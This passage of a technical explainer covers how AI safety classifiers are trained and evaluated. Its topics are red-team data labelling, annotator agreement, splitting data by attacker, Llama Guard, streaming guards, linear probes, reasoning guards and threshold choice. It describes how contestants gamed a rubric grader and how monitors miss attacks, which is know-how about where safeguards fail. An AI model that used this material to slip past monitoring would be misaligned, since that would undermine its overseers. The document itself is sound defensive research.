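However, the grid contains only the attacks that its designers thought of, and a prompt that reads like a jailbreak may not work on any real system. The team also cannot rely on live attacks to correct the grid soon, because they are rare and unpredictable. The team can use the synthetic set to build a first classifier, then red-team that classifier and use the findings to build a better one.

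### Labelling the prompt and the response

Training an input classifier requires labels for whether each prompt broke the policy, and training an output classifier requires labels for whether each response did. One yes-or-no label for the whole conversation cannot record both, because there are four possible combinations.

| What happened | Prompt label | Response label |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden request, and the model complied | Violating | Violating |
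| A forbidden request, and the model refused | Violating | Harmless |
| An innocent question, and the model gave a forbidden answer | Harmless | Violating |
| An innocent question and an innocent answer | Harmless | Harmless |

A prompt from a failed attack is still a good example of a violation for an input classifier. This matters because most attempts fail, including about 97% of those in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. For an output classifier, the refusal is an example of harmless text on a forbidden topic. Some failed attacks are useless, though. If an attacker has disguised a request so heavily that nothing forbidden remains in it, labelling the prompt a violation trains the classifier to flag the disguise.

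Developers can adapt red-team data collected by others, as Inan and colleagues did for Llama Guard. They kept only the opening prompt of each Anthropic conversation and generated new replies, making sure to include both cooperation and refusal. Meta's red team then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a policy category. They also discarded badly formatted examples.

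Meta's experts labelled prompts and responses separately, marking 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses as violating. At least 678 of the violating responses therefore answered prompts not marked as violating. This may be partly because a response can break the policy without helping anyone do harm. Under Meta's rules, if a user expressed an intention to harm themselves, even a wholly supportive reply was a violation unless it linked to suitable health resources. The method left out every later turn in a conversation, so it missed any attack that built up gradually.

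Nvidia took a cheaper route with Aegis 2.0, whose 34,248 samples consist of 16,880 prompts on their own and 17,368 prompts with responses. Human annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and Ghosh and colleagues then derived the two labels:

- The majority vote on the conversation became the prompt label.
- If that vote was "safe", the response also counted as safe.
- If the vote was "unsafe", a panel of three language models judged the response separately, since it might be a refusal.

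The panel decided between safe and unsafe by majority vote. This substantially improved the trained classifier's judgments of responses, compared with giving each response its conversation's label. The rule still handles the third row of the table badly. If people voted "unsafe" because of the reply, an innocent question is also labelled a violation. The researchers defend this by arguing that a prompt should count as unsafe if it is of a type that draws harmful answers. That makes sense for a disguised attack, but less for an innocent question where only the model's answer was harmful.

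### Disagreement among human annotators

People who read the same conversation often disagree about whether the attack in it succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reassess 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the original attackers'. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale of success. It rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure, and to at most 0.55 when the attackers' own ratings were left out. Some of the disagreement therefore came from having attackers rate their own attacks. The independent reviewers still often disagreed with each other, partly because Anthropic had chosen not to define "harmful".

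Nvidia's 12 annotators, who worked from a written taxonomy, agreed about 74% of the time, but this raw figure includes agreement by chance. If half of the items were violations, two people labelling at random would agree on 50% of them, and 74% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.48.

Developers usually collect several labels for each item and then need a rule for combining them. IBM had three people label each of 7,000 pairs and tried two rules. The rule Padhi and colleagues call "strict" counted a prompt as unsafe if at least two of the three people said so, while the "relaxed" rule required only one. The names refer to how many votes are needed, so the relaxed rule marks more items as violations, and a classifier trained on its labels will tend to flag more.

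Another option is to label ambiguous cases as ambiguous. Nvidia let annotators mark them "Needs Caution", and an operator can later choose to block or allow them, depending on the product. Annotators could also pick "Other" and describe a hazard in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues turned those descriptions into nine additional categories, including malware and fraud. Salesforce instead labels violations by severity. In its example, a request for a kitchen-appliance advertisement aimed only at women is a mild violation that might call for a warning, whereas openly hateful text calls for a block.

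### Judging by machine

Human annotation doesn't scale to hundreds of thousands of attempts, but code can do part of the labelling when a policy concerns an agent's actions. In the contest on prompt injection, a program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, such as marking an important email as read. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack, and the attempt counted as successful only if every score exceeded 7. The organizers based this cut-off on their experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

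In the 2025 contest, automated judges ruled first and government experts heard appeals. Participants have a reason to appeal when they are wrongly denied a success but not when they are wrongly granted one, so false successes are more likely to stay in the data.

Using a panel of models reduces the influence of any one model's biases, provided that the models make different mistakes. Nvidia chose its three models by how closely their labels matched those of WildGuard, an existing guardrail classifier whose licence ruled out using it directly. This is a practical way to choose a panel, but it favours models that make the same mistakes as WildGuard.

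Even a correct verdict describes only one run of an attack. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack labelled "successful" may have worked once in one try or once in fifty. Recording how many times the attack was run and how often it worked is more informative than a yes or no.

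### Grading how much forbidden detail a response holds

For some policies, whether a response is a violation depends mainly on how much help it gives. Naming a dangerous process in passing is very different from explaining it step by step. Sharma and colleagues measured this with rubrics that list the details expected in a full answer.

To write a rubric, they had the helpful-only model answer the forbidden question five times. A language model extracted the key phrases from each answer and grouped them by topic, typically 8 to 18 topics per answer, and then merged the five lists. Grading a response took several steps:

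1. If the attack had asked for the answer in code or another disguise, a model first rewrote the response in plain English.
2. A grader counted how many of the rubric's topics the response covered.
3. Another model saw the question, the response and the count, and decided whether the response really answered the question.
4. A separate check removed refusals.

The pass mark depended on how many rubric topics the average helpful-only answer covered. In the automated tests, a response had to cover at least a quarter of that number, and never fewer than two topics. For example, if the average helpful-only answer covered 8 of the merged rubric's 12 topics, a response would need to cover two. The bug bounty that tested an earlier system required half, which would be four topics in this example, and didn't include the third step.

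Participants in the bounty found ways to cheat such a grader. Long, rambling answers earned points by mentioning many topics, and some participants reworded the question until it was nearly harmless but still drew text with the right keywords. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading, and that many answers were much less useful than their high scores suggested. Using those scores directly as training labels would teach the classifier to flag long technical writing. The third step reduces this risk, and the researchers found that separating it from the counting led to fewer harmless responses being marked as harmful.

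### The harmless half

Without suitable harmless examples, a classifier can learn to flag chemical vocabulary or a style of writing instead of policy violations. If every role-play in the training data is an attack, for example, it can learn to flag all role-play. A test set drawn from the same data won't reveal either shortcut, because both give the correct labels there.

Training on ordinary traffic, such as recipes and coding questions, teaches the classifier not to flag most users' requests. But this traffic rarely resembles an attack, so it does little to stop the classifier from relying on shortcuts such as topic, vocabulary or style. The developer also needs near-misses, which share these features with a violation but are harmless. Many of Anthropic's come from the list of permitted content in its constitution. The company also added harmless questions on dangerous subjects to balance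 the attacks from its automated red teaming, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons and how civilians can protect themselves.

IBM generated harmless prompts that resemble violations, using ten types from an earlier test of excessive caution. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, harmless targets, historical events and questions about the privacy of fictional people. Salesforce also tests for excessive caution, using questions such as "How do I force kill a computer program", which a keyword filter flags.

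The training data also needs harmless examples that use the same styles as attacks. To learn that a fictional framing is not in itself a violation, the classifier must see harmless stories as well as disguised attacks. Developers sometimes deliberately forbid a style itself. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the message, because the output classifier could not read the reply. This also blocks some harmless users who want to play with puzzles.

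An output classifier can also learn to judge the topic and ignore the response if every response to a forbidden request in its training data complies. Nvidia had this problem because it generated responses with Mistral-7B, an older model that often complied with harmful prompts. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 refusals, some of which explained the dangers or suggested something safer. Adding them to the training data improved the classifier considerably. However, when one model writes the compliant answers and another writes the refusals, a classifier can learn to tell the two models apart. Having several models write both kinds of response would make that harder.

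Near-misses can also be too close to violations to be useful, like the conversations that Anthropic dropped from its chemical-weapons data. A borderline example helps only if the policy's writers would agree on its label.

### Keeping test attacks out of the training data

To estimate how well a classifier will handle new attacks, the developer keeps some of the data out of training. Meta randomly assigned three quarters of its Llama Guard data to training and the rest to evaluation. A random split works well when examples are independent, but red-team findings come in groups of related examples.

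In the prompt-injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario, but an attack with one character changed still counted as new. When they searched the successful attacks for similar wording, they found 63 versions of one template, all from one person, that had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A random three-to-one split would put about 47 of these in the training data and 16 in the test set. The classifier could catch all 16 by memorising the template, so its score on them would not measure how well it catches attacks that other people devise.

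The remedy is to split the data by red-teamer, putting all of one person's attacks either in training or in the test. This requires recording who wrote each attack. In the same contest, four people had each written an entire cluster of near-identical attacks, and this rule would have kept each cluster together. It would not have worked for a fifth cluster, to which nine people contributed. Because participants copy each other and use the same published tricks, a careful developer also links attacks with similar wording, whoever wrote them, and keeps each linked group on one side of the split. Another option is to hold out a whole campaign, such as the last week of a contest, which is closer to the real task of handling attacks that appear after training.

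These splits leave less data for training and make the test results less precise. When about 50 people have written 80% of a collection, holding out ten of the busiest could remove a large share of the training examples. The test would then measure performance against only ten people's habits, even if it contained thousands of attacks.

Sharma and colleagues instead held out attack techniques. They tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from methods and text transformations that they had not used to vary the training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks. This was a fair test of the input classifier because the prompts were unfamiliar to it. The output classifier, however, did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers offer two explanations. The unfamiliar techniques changed the prompts, so the responses were not necessarily new to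 a classifier that reads only responses. The held-out jailbreaks also tended to make the guarded model answer badly, and bad answers may look more suspicious.

Synthetic data can leak between training and test sets in less obvious ways. A translated or reworded prompt is still the same prompt, so the developer has to split the originals into the two sets before creating variants. Salesforce altered safe examples to make some of the unsafe ones in both its training data and its private test set of around 10,000 business examples. If the alteration leaves traces, a classifier could score well by detecting them.

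Salesforce also tests its production models on public datasets that it did not use for training, which is a stronger check if those datasets are independent of the training data. Meta, IBM and Nvidia all included Anthropic's crowd data in their training sets, so a test set from one of them may contain prompts that a classifier was already trained on through another dataset. To avoid this overlap, Gray Swan keeps the benchmark from its 2025 contest on a private leaderboard and refreshes it through new competitions. Developers can't train on the benchmark, but outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's labels.

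## Training the classifier

Training adjusts a classifier's weights so that its scores agree with the labels. The developer measures disagreement with a loss function, usually binary cross-entropy for a yes-or-no label. If the classifier gives an item probability p of being a violation, the loss is −log p when the item is a violation and −log(1 − p) when it is harmless. A violation scored at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one scored at 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most.

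Most developers fine-tune an existing language model, which means they continue its training on their own labelled examples. They choose among five main designs.

| Design | Input | Output | Training objective | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes a verdict | Policy and conversation | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Predict the correct verdict token by token | One pass through a model with billions of parameters |
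| Encoder with label heads | Finished prompt and response | One score per label | Cross-entropy on each label | One pass through a much smaller model |
| Streaming classifier | The answer so far | A new score after every token | Cross-entropy at many points in the answer | One small step per token |
| Linear probe | The guarded model's own activations | A new score after every token | Cross-entropy weighted towards suspicious tokens | Almost nothing |
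| Reasoning guard | Policy and conversation | Written reasoning, then a verdict | Predict the reasoning and verdict, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning | Often hundreds of extra tokens |

### A language model that writes its verdict

Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, on about 10,500 labelled examples. Each example paired the policy and a conversation with the correct verdict. Training took 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data, on one machine with eight GPUs.

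"Safe" and "unsafe" are each one token in this model's vocabulary, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can be used as a score. An operator can compare this score with a threshold and skip the rest of the output. If the instructions list only one category, the score applies to that category, so scoring six categories separately takes six runs.

Inan and colleagues also made altered copies of their examples (data augmentation). In some copies they deleted categories that the conversation did not violate. In others they deleted every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They shuffled the category numbers too, so that the model could not memorize that a particular number always meant criminal planning. These copies train the model to check the list it receives, but they use only the same six categories, so the model gets no practice with unfamiliar rules, and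 Llama Guard 3 later did badly on the unfamiliar financial policy described earlier.

### An encoder with label heads

An encoder reads the whole text in both directions at once, unlike a model built to write text, which processes it from left to right. The encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, from which a small final layer, called a head, computes a score. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) built a guard called LeanGuard on ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Its three heads score whether the request is harmful, whether the model complied and whether the response is harmful. One pass through the encoder produces all three scores, and the training loss is the sum of the three cross-entropies.

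Na reports results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The classifier in the report's first table, with 67% precision and 90% recall, would have an F1 of about 77 out of 100. LeanGuard averaged 82.9 on public benchmarks after training on 127,465 conversations, and still reached 81.4 with a quarter of them. A small encoder is therefore easy to retrain when the policy changes, provided that someone relabels the data.

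Labellers of red-team data often disagree, so a developer also needs to know how much wrong labels harm a classifier. When Na flipped 30% of LeanGuard's training labels at random, F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. Real mistakes are probably harder to cope with than random flips, because labellers tend to err in the same direction on the same borderline cases, and a classifier can learn a consistent error as if it were part of the policy.

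An encoder of this kind is tied to fixed categories. It also suits finished text better than streamed text, because it would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

### The recipe for Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues assembled the training data for the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model wrote queries for all the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals.
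2. The researchers augmented these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), applying known jailbreak techniques and combining several such changes.
3. They added attacks from automated red teaming, except for the chemical-weapons classifiers.
4. They added large pools of harmless inputs and outputs, which came from outside contractors and not from the company's users.

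Augmentation relies on an example keeping the same label after it is altered. A request for help buying a restricted chemical still breaks the policy when translated into Portuguese, so one labelled example can yield dozens. The training set for the prototype that outside red-teamers attacked also included augmented harmless examples.

Much like Llama Guard, the input classifier is a fine-tuned language model that receives the prompt inside a template describing the task and predicts the verdict as its next token. When Anthropic later wanted a classifier that reads the prompt and response together, Cunningham and colleagues found that input classifiers trained this way already did this well, so they used them without special training.

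Giving a strong general-purpose model the rules and asking it to classify avoids all this work, but it performed worse in tests by Sharma and colleagues. Their trained classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether Sonnet was given instructions alone, step-by-step reasoning or 32 examples in the prompt. The trained classifiers also refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run.

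The researchers then found that, at a fixed false-positive rate, recall generally rose with the size of the classifier, the amount of training data and the number of augmentations. Larger input classifiers also lost less recall when tested on held-out attack techniques instead of familiar ones. However, larger classifiers need more compute to screen each request.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

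The output classifier is a language model with an added head that gives a new probability after every token. The system stores its earlier calculations, so each new token requires only one more step.

The labels, however, describe whole answers. Nobody marked the token at which an answer became harmful. The training loss handles this by asking every partial answer, or prefix, to predict the label of the complete one:

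loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, …, T

T is the number of tokens in the answer, y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, pₜ is the classifier's probability of harm after t tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The next-token loss is the ordinary objective for training a language model. It acts as regularization, which discourages the model from losing its language-modeling ability as it fits the labels. λ sets the weight of this loss.

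The simplest choice for pₜ is the head's probability at token t. Every token then contributes its own correction, and training is stable. But this choice does not match how the system works in deployment, where a stopped answer stays stopped even if later tokens would have looked harmless.

The alternative is the cumulative maximum, which sets pₜ to the highest probability so far. If the head gives the three tokens of a harmless answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, using them directly adds 0.11 + 1.20 + 0.22 = 1.53 to the loss. Under the cumulative maximum they become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, and the loss rises to 2.51. The false alarm at the second token now affects the loss for the rest of the answer, just as it would affect a user by cutting off the rest of the answer. In a harmful answer, one confident detection counts for all later tokens, so the classifier doesn't have to keep its score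 high.

Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token produces a correction. They therefore phased it in:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × (probability at token t) + ω × (highest probability so far)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the third token in the example counts as 0.45, halfway between 0.2 and 0.7.

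### Linear probes

While the guarded model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, which converts to a probability of harm. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, and negative values mean harm is less likely than not. The probe needs no second language model because the guarded model has already done most of the computation.

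Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is also trained on labels for whole answers but has to score partial text. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, an ordinary loss pulls the opening's score towards 1 for the harmful answer and towards 0 for the other. The score settles near 0.5, even though the opening is harmless. The researchers changed the training in two ways to prevent this and to reduce false alarms.

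First, they averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of +6, that one token looks almost certainly harmful on its own. The average is about −3.4, far below the level that would suggest harm. It reaches that level only when several tokens in a row look harmful. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

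The second change is a softmax-weighted loss. Softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at token t, the weight of that token is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all scored tokens s

and the loss for the exchange is the sum of wₜ × BCE over those tokens. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. A very high temperature would weight all tokens equally.

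The table shows four positions in an invented exchange at temperature 1. The last two columns give the cross-entropy at each position before weighting.

| Smoothed logit | Probability of harm | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

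If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.09, against a plain average of 1.95, which is high mostly because the probe gave the opening low scores. The opening tokens hardly count in the weighted loss, so the probe can score a harmless beginning as harmless with little penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.93, against a plain average of 0.95, because the confident false alarm at the end has nearly all the weight. Both effects suit a system in which a single flag ends the answer.

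Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, using about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose material was not in the training data. They set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, also beating the cumulative maximum, whether or not it was phased in. A window of about 16 tokens gave the best performance, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

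Probes using activations from every layer had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. Training on more than about a quarter of the data did not help.

In the same test, the full probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another classifier about a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either did. The test used recorded attacks from red-teamers who had not been trying to fool this probe, so it does not measure how well the probe holds up against someone who is. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each new model it releases.

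### Streaming guards that work from text alone

A company that rents access to a model usually cannot see its activations, so it needs a streaming guard that works from the text. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each size has one version that generates a verdict on finished text and another, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that scores text as it appears. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version has one set of heads for the user's prompt and another for each token of the response. Both sets predict a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category.

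Constitutional Classifiers learn from labels on whole answers. The Qwen team instead tries to find the token where the harm begins in an unsafe response. It cuts the response after each token, has several language models continue the text from there, and uses the full-text version of Qwen3Guard to judge the results. If the continuations tend to be unsafe, the harm has probably begun by that token. Another language model then checks the chosen token.

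In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) use similar continuations to train StreamGuard to forecast how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be, rather than find an exact boundary. For each prefix, they drew 16 continuations, four from each of four models, had Qwen3Guard score them and used the average as the training target. If 12 were harmful and four harmless, the target would be 0.75. A prefix that ends with a promise of instructions for a crime can get a high score before the first instruction appears, while an opening such as "The" gets a low one.

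The targets are assigned to stretches of text rather than to one model's tokens, so the same data can train guards built on other language models. On 813 unsafe responses, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the sentence where the harm began and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size stopped 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. The harm began in the first sentence in 91% of cases, so the test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful late. The two guards also started from different language models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, so the forecasting objective may not account for the whole difference.

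Streaming guards are especially prone to false alarms because they make so many decisions. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several of them, counts a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it will still interrupt about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces the problem by requiring two unsafe predictions in a row, roughly as averaging does for the probe.

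### Distilling a large judge into a small guard

Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the judgments of a large one. The large model may be too slow to screen every message, but it only has to label the training data once.

The Qwen team labelled most of its data this way. Its training set has more than 1.19 million examples, some written by people and some by models. To stop the guard from relying on wording, the team paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Several large Qwen models then voted on each label. Measured against human labels on one set of examples, the combined votes reached an F1 above 0.9 (90 on the scale used here).

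In a second round, the team corrected the remaining label errors by splitting the data in half, training models on one half and using them to correct the labels in the other, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The split matters because a model tends to repeat the labels it was trained on, including the wrong ones. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, this round raised the average F1 of the 4-billion-parameter guard by between 0.5 and 1.1 points. The gain is small, but running the guard takes no extra compute.

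The team used the same division to find borderline cases. Doubling the share of safe examples in the training data had made a guard more permissive. The team therefore trained one strict and one lenient model on different mixtures, applied both to the other half of the data and labelled an example "controversial" where they disagreed. An operator can later treat these examples as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which has a permissive policy, the new label raised F1 from 70.2 to 80.2 in loose mode. On Nvidia's stricter Aegis benchmark, it raised F1 from 86.1 to 90.9 in strict mode. In each case the other mode did worse than a guard without the label. The headline averages in the technical report use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator could make that choice only after testing both modes on its own labelled data.

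A student can also learn from soft labels, such as 0.7, which reflect the teacher's uncertainty, instead of hard labels of 0 or 1. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels from a large classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, but found that hard labels from the synthetic data worked about as well.

The guard also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge fails to recognize a euphemism, it labels every example containing that euphemism as harmless, and the guard learns to let them through. Testing the guard against the same judge would not reveal the problem, so the developer needs some labels from people. StreamGuard, which was trained on Qwen3Guard's scores, also scored lower than full-text Qwen3Guard on finished responses. Kavumba and colleagues report averages of 81.9 for StreamGuard and 83.6 for Qwen3Guard in the 8-billion-parameter versions, though StreamGuard's task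 was harder because it judged one token at a time.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Some developers train a guard to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. They copy the approach from mathematical tasks, where working step by step helps language models a great deal.

Na tested whether reasoning improves accuracy by training two copies of a small Llama model, one to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to give the verdict alone. The copies had the same starting weights, data and training schedule. The data came from GuardReasoner, an existing reasoning guard, and included a verdict and written reasoning for each conversation. Over three runs each, the copy with reasoning averaged an F1 of 81.35 and the copy without it 81.42.

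The published GuardReasoner, which went through a longer training process on the same base model, reached 82.05. LeanGuard, the small encoder, scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the compute. LeanGuard differs in architecture and starting model as well as in reasoning, so its score shows only that a small classifier can be good enough. The evidence about reasoning comes from comparing the two Llama copies.

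Na also tested whether the reasoning affected the verdict. When GuardReasoner generated its reasoning again, the final verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. A linear probe on its activations gave almost the same probability of harm near the start of the reasoning as at the end. GuardReasoner seems to have reached most of its verdicts before it generated the explanation.

The written reasoning may even reduce the number of violations caught when operators need very few false alarms. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of violations and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. After a reasoning guard has written its reasoning, its scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, whether the verdict is right or wrong, so adjusting the threshold does little to separate mistaken verdicts from correct ones.

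These results come from benchmarks that cover broad, familiar kinds of harm. *AdaGuard*, from the bank Capital One, describes a guard for policies that change from one request to the next. The guard receives an input with a list of rules and gives a verdict on each rule. In its three modes, it reasons about every rule, about none, or only about those it predicts will be difficult.

The bank's researchers first fine-tuned small general-purpose models on examples of all three modes. This taught the models the format, but they almost stopped reasoning in the third mode. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same case, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. When the model chose to reason about a rule, the researchers also had it judge the same rule without reasoning and based the reward on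 both verdicts.

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Correct | Correct | +1.0 for a hard rule, +0.8 for an easy one |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Correct | −1.25 |

The reward is thus highest when the reasoning corrects a mistake and lowest when it introduces one. A separate judge model also graded the reasoning, and its grade could raise or lower the reward, but a good grade could never reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or raise the reward for unnecessary reasoning. When the researchers left out the comparison with the unreasoned verdict, the model soon reasoned about nearly every rule. With both features, it reasoned about 37% of them and was just as accurate.

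Reinforcement learning raised the F1 of the guard built on Google's Gemma model from 76.5 to 80.1 on policies held out from training, and that of the guard built on Nvidia's Nemotron from 46.3 to 64.5. These gains do not settle the argument with Na, because reinforcement learning gave the models more practice at reaching correct verdicts on harder examples, and some of the improvement might have appeared without written reasoning.

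Comparing the two modes of the same trained model is a better test, and it shows a smaller benefit from reasoning. The finished Gemma version scored 86.6 on the changing policies without reasoning and 88.2 with it. (This test scored each input as a whole, so its figures are higher than those for single rules.) On the standard safety benchmarks, the two modes averaged 89.8 and 90.0, which fits Na's result. Reasoning helped mostly on difficult rules. For the Nemotron version, it raised F1 on those from 21.8 to 44.9 and made little difference on easy ones.

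Reasoning also introduced errors. By the end of training, in cases where the Gemma version chose to reason, doing so corrected the verdict it gave without reasoning about 23% of the time and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one about 17% of the time. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. In the same tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7 on the changing policies at its lowest reasoning setting and 77.7 at its highest, which took nearly eight times as long.

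Na isolated the effect of reasoning but used tasks where the right label is usually apparent at once, and suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. *AdaGuard* used the tasks where reasoning should matter most, but its "no reasoning" mode is a setting of a model that also learned to reason, not a separate copy trained on verdicts alone. Its test policies also came from the same synthetic process as its training data. Training two copies as Na did and testing them on long or changing policies would give better evidence of whether reasoning helps. *AdaGuard*'s results are consistent with the audit by Sadhu and colleagues, in which a general-purpose model could apply pairs of opposite rules only when it was allowed to reason first.

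*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards that accept images. The one without reasoning, which has 2 billion parameters, scored slightly higher on harmful responses than the reasoning guard, which has 3 billion (77.3 against 76.6), and was about 150 times faster. It scored lower on harmful prompts (75.9 against 78.7), mostly because of prompts that consisted only of an image. Na suspects the cause is the part of each model that processes images, which stayed fixed during training, and notes that the reasoning guard gave little attention to the image when it produced its verdict. But the image-processing part was fixed in both guards, so this does not by itself explain why one did better. The models also differed in size and origin, and the study did not test an otherwise identical guard with the reasoning removed.

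For many products, speed may determine whether reasoning is worth using. On the Capital One researchers' hardware, the Gemma version took 2.6 seconds per input without reasoning, 11.6 seconds when it reasoned about every rule and 7.5 seconds when it decided for itself when to reason. The delay brings little benefit to a developer with a fixed policy and a live chatbot, but it may be worthwhile for one that reviews refunds or insurance claims against a long list of exceptions.

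## Choosing the threshold: missed violations, false alarms and rare events

A trained classifier gives each exchange a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system acts. The choice depends on how much damage missed violations and false alarms each do and on how rare violations are in the product's traffic, neither of which the training loss measures.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

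If the score were an exact probability p that an item breaks the policy, the threshold would follow from the costs of the two mistakes. Call the cost of a missed violation M and the cost of a false alarm A. Letting the item through costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × A. Blocking is cheaper whenever

p > A ÷ (A + M)

When a missed violation and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.01, so the operator should block an item even if it is 98% likely to be harmless.

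Developers can rarely apply this rule directly. Nobody can reliably quantify the harm of a rare catastrophe, and scores are seldom accurate probabilities for real traffic, because training sets contain a far higher share of violations. If half the items in a classifier's training data are violations, a score of 0.9 means, at best, that the evidence favours a violation by 9 to 1. In traffic where one item in 10,000 is a violation, an item with that score has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being one. Developers therefore tend to use scores to rank items, and set the threshold by counting mistakes on test data.

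A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and a precision-recall curve does the same for precision against recall. *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall* (Salmon, 2026) applies both to COVID-19 tests. Researchers often summarize a ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random harmless item. For a chatbot filter this summary can mislead, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless messages. Only the far left of the curve matters, where the false-positive rate is well under 1%. Some comparisons of classifiers therefore fix that rate and compare recall.

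### Why most flags can be wrong

Let r be recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of items that are violations. Then

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

If 100 of one million exchanges are violations, a classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of roughly 1,095 flags are correct, so precision is about 9%.

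Halving the false-positive rate cuts false flags from 1,000 to 500 and raises precision to about 16%. Perfect recall at the original rate would barely help, because only 100 of the 1,100 flags, or about 9%, would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

Raising the threshold also cuts false flags, at the cost of recall. The table uses invented error rates for the same million exchanges.

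| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

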